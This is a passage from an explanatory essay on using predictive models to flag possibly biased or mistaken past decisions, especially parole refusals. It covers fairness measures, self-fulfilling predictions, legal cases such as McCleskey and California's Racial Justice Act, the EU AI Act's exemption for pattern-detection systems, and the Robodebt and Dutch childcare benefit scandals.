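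The company never used either model, so Li and colleagues had to estimate how applicants who weren't interviewed would have done, using the results of similar applicants who were. This is more reasonable here than in a courtroom, because the recruiters saw much the same résumé information as the models and never met the applicants. As a check, the researchers used the company's random assignment of applicants to screeners. Applicants picked by strict screeners did no better in the later stages than those picked by lenient ones, which suggests that the screeners weren't using information missing from the data to spot good applicants.

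The label is still a hiring decision, so a bias among interviewers would carry over into both models. For the few hires with performance ratings, the two models' scores tracked later performance better than the scores of a model trained to copy the recruiters. However, these people had already passed every stage of selection.

Some employers now screen applicants with general-purpose language models, which need no training on the firm's own records but have biases of their own. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a large randomised experiment in which leading models favoured women and disadvantaged Black men when qualifications were identical. *A Brave New World of Hiring* reports that an AI assessment predicted applicants' later success in the job market substantially better than recruiters did. A tool can predict well overall and still treat one group unfairly, so an employer would need to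 check both its accuracy and its fairness.

### Accurate data from an unjust past

Developers often check a model with a fairness measure, which compares its results for different groups. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) divide these measures into two kinds. A model that reproduces its labels perfectly will always pass a bias-preserving measure, however unfair the labels are, but might fail a bias-transforming one.

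The imaginary board paroled 80% of group 1 and 30% of group 2, although both groups were equally fit for release. A model that copied the board perfectly would satisfy equalised odds, a bias-preserving measure that requires equal error rates across groups, because it would have no errors when measured against the board's own decisions. The 50-point gap would remain. The same model would fail demographic parity, a bias-transforming measure that requires equal rates of parole. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that European Union anti-discrimination law aims to reduce existing inequality as well as to prevent new discrimination. They therefore recommend bias-transforming measures for decisions about people, and argue that the law may require anyone who uses a bias-preserving measure to justify it.

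The main problem with requiring equal rates is that groups may really differ in ways that matter. Kusner and Loftus, in an essay in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, point out that men commit more violent crime than women, so equal arrest rates for violence would make little sense. Equal rates also don't ensure that the right people benefit. The imaginary board could reach parity by drawing names from group 2 at random until it had paroled 80% of them. Comparing error rates is useful if the label is a reliable outcome, such as whether a defendant came to court, because a perfect prediction would then not copy anyone's prejudice.

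But reliable outcomes can have unjust causes. Kusner and Loftus imagine a lender that approves equal shares of the disabled and non-disabled people who would repay. The lender passes a common fairness test, even if fewer disabled people can afford to repay because employers discriminate against them. Kusner and Loftus propose using a causal model, a map of which facts influence which others, to estimate how a person would have fared without the discrimination. This requires assumptions that can't be confirmed from the data alone, because different causal models may fit the same records equally well.

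The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman explains why using such facts may be wrong even when they are accurate. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, she argues that people have a reason not to make an earlier injustice worse, even if someone else committed it. She has used the example of an insurer that charges victims of domestic violence more for life insurance because they are more likely to die. The insurer's prediction may be correct, but the insurer is using a wrong that someone has suffered as grounds for treating them worse. A parole board might do the same if it denied a man parole for lacking a job offer when employers had turned him down because of his race.

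Injustice has influenced so many people's education, work and health that Hellman's principle seems to count against almost any use of personal information. Ignoring an accurate prediction can also hurt other people. If a man is dangerous because of how others have treated him, releasing him puts his neighbours at risk, and they may have suffered the same injustice. Hellman can reply that compounding an injustice is only one reason against a decision, and that other reasons may outweigh it. That makes the principle easier to accept but leaves open how much weight a parole board should give it.

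Hellman's argument shows why a better label is sometimes not enough. The health program underestimated how ill Black patients were, so predicting illness more accurately would help them, whereas predicting death more accurately would only help the insurer charge abused women more. The purpose of the prediction also matters, because a hospital that finds people made ill by injustice and offers them a nurse is using the same kind of fact as the insurer, but to reduce the harm.

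### Predictions that make themselves come true

A decision can also cause the outcome that seems to justify it. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam and co-authors show that a medical model can harm patients and still look accurate afterwards. In their example, cancer patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so a hospital may decide that radiotherapy isn't worthwhile for them. But fast-growing tumours may respond best to it.

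With invented numbers, imagine 100 patients of each kind, all of whom at first receive radiotherapy. The hospital then trains a model to predict survival for one year, and stops treating anyone with a predicted chance below 50%:

| | Fast-growing tumours | Slow-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Survive when everyone gets radiotherapy | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Model's prediction | 40% | 60% |
| Survive under the new rule | 10 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

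The rule kills 30 people, yet the model now seems better at distinguishing patients who will live from those who will die. It originally ranked a patient who survived above one who died 60% of the time, counting ties as half. Under the new rule it does so 77% of the time, because withholding treatment has widened the gap in survival between patients with fast-growing tumours and the rest. The hospital could notice that patients with a predicted survival chance of 40% now survive only 10% of the time. But if it treats this as the model's error and retrains on the new records, the model will accurately predict 10% for fast-growing tumours, and treating these patients will look even more futile.

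Van Amsterdam and co-authors also prove that a model is useless for deciding on treatment if its predictions match the outcomes both before and after a hospital starts using it. In the example, the prediction of 40% could have stayed correct only if the new rule had made no difference to survival. If a model helped doctors save lives, more patients would survive than it had predicted.

Parole decisions could be self-fulfilling too. If a board kept one type of candidate in prison for ten extra years, and during that time they lost the family and job contacts that help people stay out of trouble, they might reoffend more often after release. Their record would then seem to support the refusals. Testing a model's accuracy, even on new people, wouldn't reveal the mistake. The board would have to compare similar people who received different decisions, as the study of emergency shifts did.

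### Should a better rule replace human discretion?

If a model can decide better than the people it learned from, an institution might reasonably let it decide. Bell and colleagues oppose handing decisions to models in criminal law and give three reasons for keeping human discretion and using machine learning to improve it.

Their first reason is that a person facing punishment should be heard by another human who can understand their situation. They think being heard has value even if a statistical model would reach the same decision. They quote a man whose probation terms came from an algorithm: "I can't explain my situation to a computer". A polite hearing before an official who had to follow the model's output would not meet this need, because nothing the man said could change the result.

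Bell and colleagues' second reason is that criminal law serves several values, including public safety, punishment in proportion to the crime, and recognition that people can change. A risk model accounts only for safety, and may give it too much weight because it is easier to measure. Ludwig and Mullainathan, who support the use of algorithms, partly agree. They call this problem omitted payoff bias and consider prediction better suited to bail than to sentencing, where remorse and blame also count.

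Bell and colleagues' third reason is that people can improve too, especially if software shows them their own patterns and likely errors. This is their reply to the argument that algorithms are improving quickly while human judgement is not. They admit that nobody yet knows how much people would improve.

Evidence from models that advise people before a decision is discouraging. In the health study, doctors could have corrected the model's bias by choosing sicker patients for the programme. The patients who joined were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%. In Cowgill's experiment, the screeners agreed with the algorithm about 60% of the time when they didn't know its choice and 85% when they did. They may have been right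 to defer, since their own ratings added almost nothing to its predictions, but they weren't exercising much independent judgement. Bell and colleagues' tool would avoid some of the pressure to defer, because commissioners would decide before seeing any output.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, by Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, argues that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. Discrimination by people is hard to prove because they can hide their reasons or not know them. With an algorithm, an investigator can examine the training data, the chosen outcome and the inputs, and can test it on altered files, as someone could have done with the St George's program. Someone still has to choose the outcome and the data, but those choices can leave a record. For this to work, the paper argues, the law would have to make developers keep the records and let investigators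 see them.

They also argue that an algorithm trained on a suitable outcome can help disadvantaged groups, who often suffer most from human error. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that the algorithm in the bail simulation did better than the judges on racial disparities and rearrests as well as missed court dates. A developer can also correct a faulty rule everywhere at once, as the health program's manufacturer could by changing the label. Retraining thousands of doctors would take much longer and might not work.

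Many algorithms in use fall well short of this ideal. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a review of 19 risk tools used in correctional settings, which found their predictive validity "moderate at best". They blame poor construction more than machine learning itself. Even good predictions may change little, since in some places judges returned to their old patterns within a few years of adopting an algorithm. The health study was possible because researchers had the program's inputs, outputs and objective, which companies usually keep secret.

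The case for a rule is therefore strongest where people agree on the aim, can measure it well and can inspect the rule, as with choosing which patients to test for a blocked artery. Parole meets these conditions less well, since its legal standard is vague and outcomes can be observed only for people the board releases. Replacing commissioners with a rule would also take away candidates' chance to be heard by someone with the power to decide.

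## What has to happen before a flagged decision is changed?

If commissioners keep the power to decide, a model can only give them a reason to reconsider a decision. Before anyone can change a refusal, an analyst has to get the records, and a court or agency has to accept that a pattern across many cases matters in this one. A reviewer then has to read the file, disagree with the original decision and have the authority to act.

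### Getting the records

The Recon Approach researchers had to sue California's corrections department in 2020 to get data on candidates' race. According to EFF, a digital rights organisation that represented them, the department had refused a September 2018 request and kept it in internal research review for nearly a year.

The California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation's *Opposition to Petition for Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2020) gives its reasons for refusing to release data on prisoners' race with their names. The department argued that race, when linked to a name, was part of a person's criminal record, and that an employee who released it could be committing a crime. It had collected the data to identify prisoners and thought that using it for anything else would invade their privacy. Anyone could republish the data once it was public, and people rebuilding their lives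 after prison would have had no chance to object. The department added that the team had not explained why it needed names. Researchers who wanted similar data on applicants to the state bar had asked for it in anonymous form.

Anonymous data would not have worked for this study, though it would have been a good compromise in many others. To compare Black and white candidates with similar histories, the team had to match race data to the hearing transcripts. The transcripts were already public and identified the candidates, so the matched data could not be anonymous. The court sided with the researchers, citing a "weighty public interest" in whether racial bias affected parole. The department did not appeal, and it handed over the records about two years after the request.

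The same lawsuit would probably have failed in Georgia, because the law there classifies the parole board's information as "confidential state secrets", as Bell and colleagues point out. Most American parole boards don't publish even basic statistics on grants and denials, according to the Prison Policy Initiative's *Parole in Perspective*. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2023), which advises the state legislature, found that the state's board did not publish hearing outcomes by race and that nobody outside the board regularly checked for bias. The board's report for 2025 does give grant rates by race, but outsiders can't use totals to identify individual cases to flag.

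Bell and colleagues want states to set up independent commissions with a legal right to the data, as California has done for criminal law in general. They also suggest that researchers publicise refusals to share data, so that an agency faces at least a small consequence for secrecy.

### France's ban on comparing judges

France publishes court rulings with the judges' names but forbids people to use the names to compare judges. Verfassungsblog's *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (2019), by the legal scholars Malcolm Langford and Mikael Rask Madsen, traces the ban partly to an analysis of asylum rulings that Michaël Benesty, a lawyer and machine learning expert, published in 2016. Some judges had rejected almost every asylum request and others very few, although the courts assigned cases at random. Benesty also created a website, SupraLegem, where the public could look up the differences.

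Many judges objected. In March 2019 France made it a crime to reuse the identity of judges or court clerks to "evaluate, analyse, compare or predict" their professional practices, punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000.

*Amendement n° 1425*, in which the deputies Terlier, Forteza and colleagues (2018) proposed the ban, was meant to prevent rankings that labelled one judge as harsher than another or more likely to side with women. France's Constitutional Council accepted the ban and, according to McCann FitzGerald's *France Bans Analytics of Judges’ Decisions*, noted the concern that people would use such statistics to choose their court or judge. Judges had also argued that publishing figures beside their names pressured them to move towards the average. The Chinese warning systems suggest this fear is reasonable. The magistrates' union USM (2025) adds that publishing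 judges' names endangers their privacy and safety, and it has asked parliament to remove the names.

Langford and Madsen accept that judges need protection from harassment, but think the ban goes much too far. It covers academic research as well as commercial rankings, and perhaps even ordinary legal scholarship that credits a doctrine to a particular judge. They also doubt that hiding inconsistency strengthens the courts' authority, since nobody has an interest in a legal system with biased judges.

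The ban would do little to stop someone from flagging unusual rulings, because a flagging model should leave out the judge's name anyway. But it blocks research into whether the choice of judge affects the outcome. Hong, for example, could estimate the influence of parole commissioners only because the data recorded which commissioners heard each case.

Instead of publishing judges' names, courts could give each judge a permanent code. Researchers could still compare judges, and public rankings would be harder to make, although people who knew the courts well could work out some of the codes. The blogger pommedeterresautee, who worked on SupraLegem, reports in *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33* having told an official inquiry that publishing names added nothing to this kind of analysis but created a risk of misuse.

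In 2026 the French government proposed removing the names of judges and clerks from published rulings. According to an amendment on the Assemblée nationale's website, the aim was to prevent people from profiling court staff with generative AI. In June deputies adopted an amendment by Houlié that deleted the proposal from the bill at that stage. In *Amendement n° 6*, Houlié (2026) argued that removing the names would make rulings harder to understand and analyse, and would weaken the rights of the defence.

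### The death penalty in Georgia

Even good records and a clear pattern may not help a person whose case is part of that pattern. Georgia sentenced Warren McCleskey, a Black man, to death for killing a white police officer during a robbery in 1978. His lawyers relied on David Baldus's study of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s. Georgia's courts had imposed the death penalty in 11% of the cases with white victims and 1% of those with Black victims. Baldus and his co-authors adjusted for 39 other factors that could have explained some of the gap, and still found that killing a white person multiplied the odds of a death sentence by 4.3.

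In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the US Supreme Court assumed the study was statistically valid but rejected the claim by five votes to four. Justice Lewis Powell wrote for the majority that McCleskey had to prove that the decision makers in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose. Powell also worried that prisoners could bring the same argument against any kind of sentence on behalf of any group. Justice William Brennan replied in dissent that this sounded like "a fear of too much justice". Powell thought that legislatures were the right place for such arguments.

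In his dissent, Brennan also used the study to estimate how likely it was that McCleskey was sentenced to death because his victim was white. In cases about as serious as his, courts imposed death sentences on 34% of defendants whose victims were white and 14% of those whose victims were Black. If the study had accounted for every other relevant difference, then out of 100 such defendants with white victims, about 14 would have received a death sentence whatever the victim's race, and about 20 more received one because the victim was white. A prisoner in McCleskey's position would therefore have had a 59% chance (20 out of 34) of being one of the 20, but nobody could tell which of the 34 they were.

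A probability of 59% would be enough for a court that asked only whether race had more likely than not made the difference. It did not meet Powell's requirement for evidence about the motives of a particular prosecutor or jury, and Georgia executed McCleskey in 1991. The threshold for a second look is much lower than either of these standards, because its purpose is to find out whether the decision was wrong. For someone facing execution, even a 10% chance of error would be a good reason to reopen the file.

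### California's Racial Justice Act

California's legislature took up Powell's invitation with its Racial Justice Act of 2020, which expressly rejects the reasoning in *McCleskey* and lets defendants challenge a charge, conviction or sentence without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. Some claims under the Act concern what happened in one case, such as a racist remark by a juror or a police officer. Others depend on comparison. A prisoner can show that he received a longer sentence than people of other races who had committed the same offence in similar circumstances, and that courts in the county more often gave longer sentences to people of his race. He can make the same argument about the race of victims, as McCleskey tried to do. He has to show only that a violation is more likely than not.

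At first the Act applied only to new judgments. A second law, passed in 2022, extended it to old ones in stages. The first stage, in 2023, covered people sentenced to death or facing deportation because of a conviction. People serving felony sentences in prison were added in 2024, and since January 2026 the Act has covered felony judgments of any age. If a court finds a violation in an old case, it can set aside the conviction or sentence and order new proceedings, or reduce the sentence.

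The courts soon had to decide how much evidence a defendant needs before the state must disclose its records. In *Young v. Superior Court* (2022), a Black man charged with a drug offence wanted the prosecutor's records of similar cases. The appeal court ruled that he needed only a plausible factual basis for thinking a violation might have occurred. A stricter test would have been circular, because he would have needed the records to prove that he should have them.

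Defendants have to show more than this to get a full hearing. In *Mosby v. Superior Court* (2024), a Black defendant facing the death penalty in Riverside County combined statistics on the county's charging decisions with examples of similar killings in which prosecutors had not sought death for defendants of other races. The appeal court held that this was enough for a hearing. In 2023 a trial judge in Contra Costa County went further and threw out gang-related charges carrying life without parole in one case, after finding that prosecutors had brought such charges more often against Black defendants accused of murder.

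The examples of similar cases help connect the pattern to the individual, which is what Powell wanted evidence of motive to do. A flagging tool could find such examples quickly. But the Act covers charges, convictions and sentences, not parole refusals, so someone whose refusal looks suspicious still has to rely on the parole board or an ordinary court challenge.

Those challenges rarely succeed. In New York, according to the Vera Institute of Justice's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process*, courts overturn a parole refusal only if it shows "irrationality bordering on impropriety". A prisoner who meets that standard wins only a new interview with the board. A new interview is reasonable when the first hearing missed something, but it doesn't help much if most commissioners would make the same mistake.

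### Fifteen years of quality review

Bell and colleagues suggest sending the flagged cases to the agency's own review unit, to an independent auditor, or to lawyers who could file appeals. An internal unit is the easiest to set up, but one of the best studies of how well such a unit works had discouraging results.

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides whether former soldiers were wrongly refused disability benefits. For almost fifteen years, it picked 5% of its judges' draft decisions at random and had staff lawyers check them. If the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before it went out. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader, Ames and Marcus, 2019) analysed nearly 600,000 cases and found no fewer appeals or reversals among the checked cases than among the rest. Random selection made the two groups comparable, and the sample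 was large enough to rule out all but a very small effect from the checks.

Ho and his co-authors blame the Board's use of the reviews to calculate its official accuracy rate, which meant that every error the lawyers recorded made the Board look worse. The lawyers therefore applied a lenient standard, and the Board reported accuracy above 90% while the court above it found fault with most of the decisions that veterans appealed. Some gap is expected, because veterans presumably appealed the weaker decisions, but this one was very large. If, for example, the court would send back 40 of every 100 drafts but the lawyers count only 6 as errors, at least 34 faulty decisions still go out even if the judges fix all 6.

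Reviewing a flagged list might catch more mistakes than reviewing a random 5% of decisions, since the list should contain more of them. But a reviewer with a reason to overlook mistakes can overlook them in a flagged file too.

The Appeals Council of the US Social Security Administration, which reviews disability benefit decisions by the agency's hearing judges, has used its reviews mainly to teach. Gerald Ray, who helped run the Council, and the law professor Jeffrey Lubbers describe in *A Government Success Story* (2015) how its staff began to record the reason each time they sent a case back. The agency could then see which errors were common and design training to address them. It also built a tool that showed each judge how often the Council returned that judge's decisions and why, and let the judge compare those figures with colleagues' figures.

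This feedback can improve even decisions that nobody appeals, because a judge who learns about an error in one case can avoid it in later ones. Ray and Lubbers report improvements, but the agency changed several things at once and didn't randomly assign judges to get feedback. Their account is therefore much weaker evidence of success than the veterans' study is of failure. The feedback is also based on the Council's judgements, so it will pass on any mistake that the Council shares with the hearing judges.

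### Basketball referees and publicity

Decision makers sometimes change their behaviour just from learning about a pattern in their decisions. Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers studied how often National Basketball Association referees penalised Black and white players between 1991 and 2004. They found that players received up to 4% fewer fouls when the three referees were of their own race. The league had not assigned referees by race, so the players' conduct was unlikely to explain the difference. The method didn't require anyone to decide which fouls were correct.

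The study became national news in May 2007. Pope, Price and Wolfers later used the publicity as a natural experiment in *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*. The bias had continued in the seasons between the end of the original study's data and the news coverage, but it disappeared in the seasons after the coverage. As far as the researchers could establish, the league had not changed the referees' training or incentives in response, so they concluded that the referees had probably corrected themselves.

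This is encouraging for studies of whole systems because it suggests that publishing a pattern can improve decisions without a new law or a review of each case. But referees work in front of large crowds and the league monitors their calls, so they had good reason to expect people to look for the bias once it was published. A parole commissioner works in a prison hearing room and may hear nothing more about a pattern after its publication. One league is also limited evidence for predicting what judges would do.

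Publicity also came too late to help players the referees had already treated unfairly. An undeserved foul from 2005 does a player little lasting harm, but a person whom a biased commissioner denied parole that year may still be in prison. Even if the commissioners had reformed as completely as the referees did, the board would still have to review the old denials.

### How reviewers might respond to a flag

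Reviewers know that a model flagged the decision as unusual, and they could give the flag too much weight or too little. Research on model advice shows that both errors are common, but most of it concerns people who receive the advice before they make a decision, so it is only indirect evidence about reviewers.

Judges seem to give advice little weight. *Man and machine* describes the first randomised trial of a risk score in real courts, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, including cases in which they would have made the same decision anyway. They made about as many errors as judges who didn't see it. In Virginia, judges often overruled a tool that recommended alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders, and its influence declined over time. Their departures from its advice were associated with longer sentences for Black offenders.

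Overruling a model can improve a decision. The same review reports a study of 62 judges in which a minority did better than the algorithm when they overruled it. These judges considered useful details that the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges tended to jail people with an address in another state, which was a poor predictor of how they would behave.

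Radiologists in one experiment were much less accurate when they were shown wrong suggestions that they were told came from an AI system. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82% to about 45%.

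In another experiment, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) found that radiologists gave an AI system's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion, but also treated it as independent evidence, even though the system had examined the same X-ray. Parole reviewers could easily count the same evidence twice in this way. If a model flags a refusal because the man has a long clean record, a reviewer who reads the transcript and is impressed by that record might take it as a second reason to doubt the refusal, when it is the same reason the model flagged the case.

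Reviewers may also have biases that a carefully designed score does not correct. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, show that hiding a person's group from the model can make the final human decisions less equal. For example, a reviewer might believe that 30% of flagged refusals are mistakes in group 1 but only 10% in group 2, when the true figure is 20% in both. If the model ignores group, she sees only the overall figure of 20%, which matches the average of her two beliefs, so she keeps both. If she sees the model's figure for each group and gives it three times as much weight as her own belief, her estimates move to 22.5% and 17.5%, and the gap between them shrinks from 20 percentage points to 5.

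Gillis and her co-authors tested the idea by asking participants to estimate how well other people had done in a maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with the average score of similar people. When that average combined men and women, participants rated women lower overall, although the women had done better. When they saw separate averages for men and women, the difference disappeared. The results were preliminary, and participants seem mostly to have misjudged how education related to scores for each gender, rather than rating women below men with the same profile.

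A board could avoid some of these problems with the blind comparison of flagged and random refusals described earlier. It could also tell half the reviewers about the flags from the start. If those reviewers overturned 20% of the flagged refusals and the others only 12%, knowing about the flags would account for the difference. That knowledge might have made them read more carefully or simply defer to the model. An independent panel could reread a sample of the extra reversals to find out which.

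On the present evidence, the review is the weakest of these steps. Secrecy can stop an audit altogether, as it would in Georgia, but a court opened California's records, and a statute overcame the Supreme Court's objection to statistical proof. The veterans' board already had the complete files, trained lawyers and a chance to correct each error before it did harm, yet its reviews made no measurable difference. A more accurate model would not have solved that problem, because the lawyers worked for an agency that looked better when they found fewer mistakes.

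## Does a corrective purpose justify lighter rules?

A model used to find errors in past decisions might need fewer legal safeguards than one that helps make decisions. If it flags a parole refusal and the reviewer upholds the refusal, the candidate is no worse off than before. The European Union has written a version of this idea into law. The argument works well for reviews that can only give people another chance, but governments also correct past decisions by demanding money back, which did enormous harm in Australia and the Netherlands.

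### Choosing which cases to reopen

A Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis with the help of COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. The company that made COMPAS kept its formula secret. Loomis argued that using the score denied him due process, the right to a fair procedure before the state takes away someone's liberty or property, because he could not check the score or get a sentence based on his own case. In 2016 the state's supreme court disagreed, reasoning that he could check the data that went into the score and that judges were free to disregard the score.

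Laqueur and Copus discuss the case in their 2020 article and argue that using a model to screen rulings for review raises much less concern. Choosing which rulings to examine has never involved much procedure, because fully assessing each one at that stage would amount to hearing the appeal. They think it makes little difference to due process whether a court screens cases with a model or with fees and a quick look by staff.

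They also argue that a court could publish its screening model. A defendant who learned how to get a low risk score might go free, but a litigant who gamed the screening model would gain only a review, where a weak case would probably fail again. Courts could hold public competitions to build the model, so that no company could keep it secret.

The argument for lighter rules is convincing when the review is an extra. If a parole board starts rereading its 200 most unusual refusals, everyone else keeps whatever rights to review they already had. The argument is less convincing when the score is used to ration something people already had. Laqueur and Copus suggest that courts could raise filing fees as the estimated degree of error falls, which would discourage hopeless appeals while letting confident litigants override the score. Suppose an appeal costs $100 if the loss looks unusual and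 $1,000 if it looks normal. If a court routinely and wrongly rules against one group, those losses will look normal, and members of that group will have to pay $1,000 to appeal. Someone facing the higher fee should at least be able to see the score and challenge it.

### Race as an input

In their New York parole study, Laqueur and Copus included race among the features that predicted arrests. A state that used such a model to decide parole could expect a constitutional challenge on equal protection grounds, and the New York board is not legally allowed to consider race. Laqueur and Copus regard these objections as less relevant to their study because its only purpose was to evaluate the board. They also ran the model without race to check that their estimates didn't depend on it.

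Including race can make an evaluation more accurate. Suppose police search Black men so much more often that a Black man with three drug arrests has typically committed no more drug offences than a white man with one. A model of violent crime that has no data on race would associate the extra arrests with higher risk and overstate the Black man's risk. A model that includes race can give those arrests less weight. Data on race also allowed Laqueur and Copus to estimate that a board choosing candidates by risk could have released more people while eliminating racial disparities in release.

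Evaluation is harder to separate from decision making once it produces a list of names. A study that reports a gap in grant rates doesn't treat any candidate differently. But a board that adopts Bell and colleagues' idea would flag a Black candidate's refusal when the model would have predicted a grant for an otherwise identical candidate of another race. Race would then help determine who gets a second chance. American courts scrutinise any official use of race to choose between individuals, even when the aim is to help, as in the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious college admissions.

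A board could reduce this legal risk by using race only to find the problem. If a study showed that commissioners were refusing Black candidates more often because they lacked job offers, the board could reread every refusal that relied on the lack of a job offer, whatever the candidate's race.

### The exemption in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, imposes strict duties, including risk management, documentation and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. An annex lists the uses that count as high-risk, in areas such as education, employment, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. But Article 6(3) allows the provider of a listed system, usually the organisation that develops it, to treat the system as not high-risk if it meets one of four conditions.

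Condition (c) comes close to describing corrective use. It covers systems that detect patterns in decisions, or deviations from earlier patterns, provided nobody intends them to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set three limits on it:

- The person making the original assessment must have finished it. The Chinese systems that warn judges while a ruling is still a draft would fail this test.
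- The system may only compare the decision with earlier ones. It may not infer criteria from past decisions and use them to propose a new assessment.
- The human review must be meaningful and comprehensive, and must take into account what the first decision maker considered. The system should therefore give information about the discrepancy instead of only raising a flag.

The second limit is awkward for machine learning, because any model trained on past decisions learns something like criteria from them. Telling a reviewer that a board paroled 90% of similar candidates is a comparison, but a reviewer in a hurry might treat it as a proposal to grant parole.

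The Commission illustrates its interpretation with examples from several areas:

| What the system does | Classification in the draft | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flags sudden changes in a teacher's grading for a person to investigate | Exempt | A person decides whether to change any grade |
| Looks for patterns and deviations in completed checks of benefit eligibility | Can be exempt | It doesn't propose outcomes or rate staff |
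| Looks for patterns and deviations in completed asylum and visa files | Exempt | It serves quality reporting, not live cases |
| Looks for unusual recruitment decisions and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics | High-risk | It profiles the recruiters |
| Flags benefit applications for a person to check for fraud | High-risk | A flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal |

A system that profiles people cannot qualify for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or likely behaviour. In its briefing *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke expects this to rule out the exemption for most systems used in recruitment, credit, migration and law enforcement.

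Models of outcomes probably wouldn't qualify for the exemption either. A model that predicts whether a defendant will miss court evaluates that person's likely behaviour, whereas a model that predicts only what an official will decide is more likely to qualify. The lighter rules may therefore favour models of decisions and leave the full duties on models of outcomes, even though only models of outcomes can detect errors that most officials share.

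The profiling rule also makes it unclear how far an exempt system may study individual decision makers. The grading tool compares each teacher with their own past grades, yet the Commission treats it as exempt. The recruitment tool isn't exempt because it also evaluates the recruiters. A tool that ranked parole commissioners by strictness would fall between these two cases. Classifying it as high-risk would only add duties, whereas France bans comparing judges.

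The Commission wants all four conditions read narrowly, because they remove rules that protect fundamental rights. Adding a human isn't enough to qualify, and the system should not materially influence a decision's outcome. Taken literally, this second requirement would make flagging useless, since a flag helps only if some decisions change. The draft partly addresses this problem by accepting that, under condition (c), a comparison may inform a human review that replaces the original assessment.

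A provider that uses the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Regulators can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. But the provider first decides for itself whether the exemption applies, and if it claims the exemption, neither it nor the organisation using the system has to meet the other high-risk duties.

The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and, as Osborne Clarke reports, accepted comments until 23 July. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. Even a final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

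The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. The European Parliament voted on 16 June to postpone them, and the Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The rules for the uses listed in the annex now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives delays to the necessary technical standards as one reason for the postponement. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their existing high-risk systems comply, according to the draft guidelines.

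### Robodebt

Condition (c) doesn't distinguish between corrections that give people something and corrections that take something away. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows why the difference matters. It looked for past overpayments of benefits using a simple calculation called income averaging, not machine learning.

Australians who claimed unemployment and similar benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, because each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office had only each person's total earnings over a longer period, often a whole year. Robodebt spread that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the system treated the difference as a sign of overpayment.

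Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 in that fortnight. A woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, loses her job, and claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. She earns nothing while claiming and reports everything accurately, so she correctly receives A$6,500. Averaging spreads her wages over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each. On that income she would have been entitled to only A$50 a fortnight, or A$650 in total. The calculation therefore produces a debt of A$5,850 that she doesn't owe.

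Before Robodebt, the government had compared tax and benefit records for years, but staff investigated the mismatches and could ask employers for details. They handled about 20,000 cases a year. Under Robodebt, the government sent out as many as 20,000 letters a week and left recipients to explain the difference, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the evidence, the averaged figure could become a debt. The government used private debt collectors and took money from people's tax refunds.

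In November 2019, the government conceded in a case brought by Deanna Amato that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt. It later agreed to refund the money it had collected on that basis. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

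In its 2023 report, a royal commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

Comparing the two sets of records was a reasonable way to choose files for a second look. A reviewer with the woman's payslips would have seen that she stopped working mid-year. Robodebt largely removed human review and treated a mismatch as proof of a debt unless the person could disprove it.

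The AI Act might not cover a scheme like this. The European Commission says automated decision-making counts as AI under the Act only if the system infers how to produce its outputs, and a program that divides by 26 probably doesn't infer anything. Rules that cover only machine learning would therefore miss one of the most harmful corrections on record.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority used a machine learning model to select cases, which officials then reviewed. The Netherlands pays childcare benefit in advance and settles the final amount later, so the authority regularly reopens payments that families have already spent. For years it applied an all-or-nothing rule. Parents who could not show they had paid their own full share of the childcare costs could lose the benefit for the whole year, even if only a small amount was missing. Some had to repay tens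 of thousands of euros.

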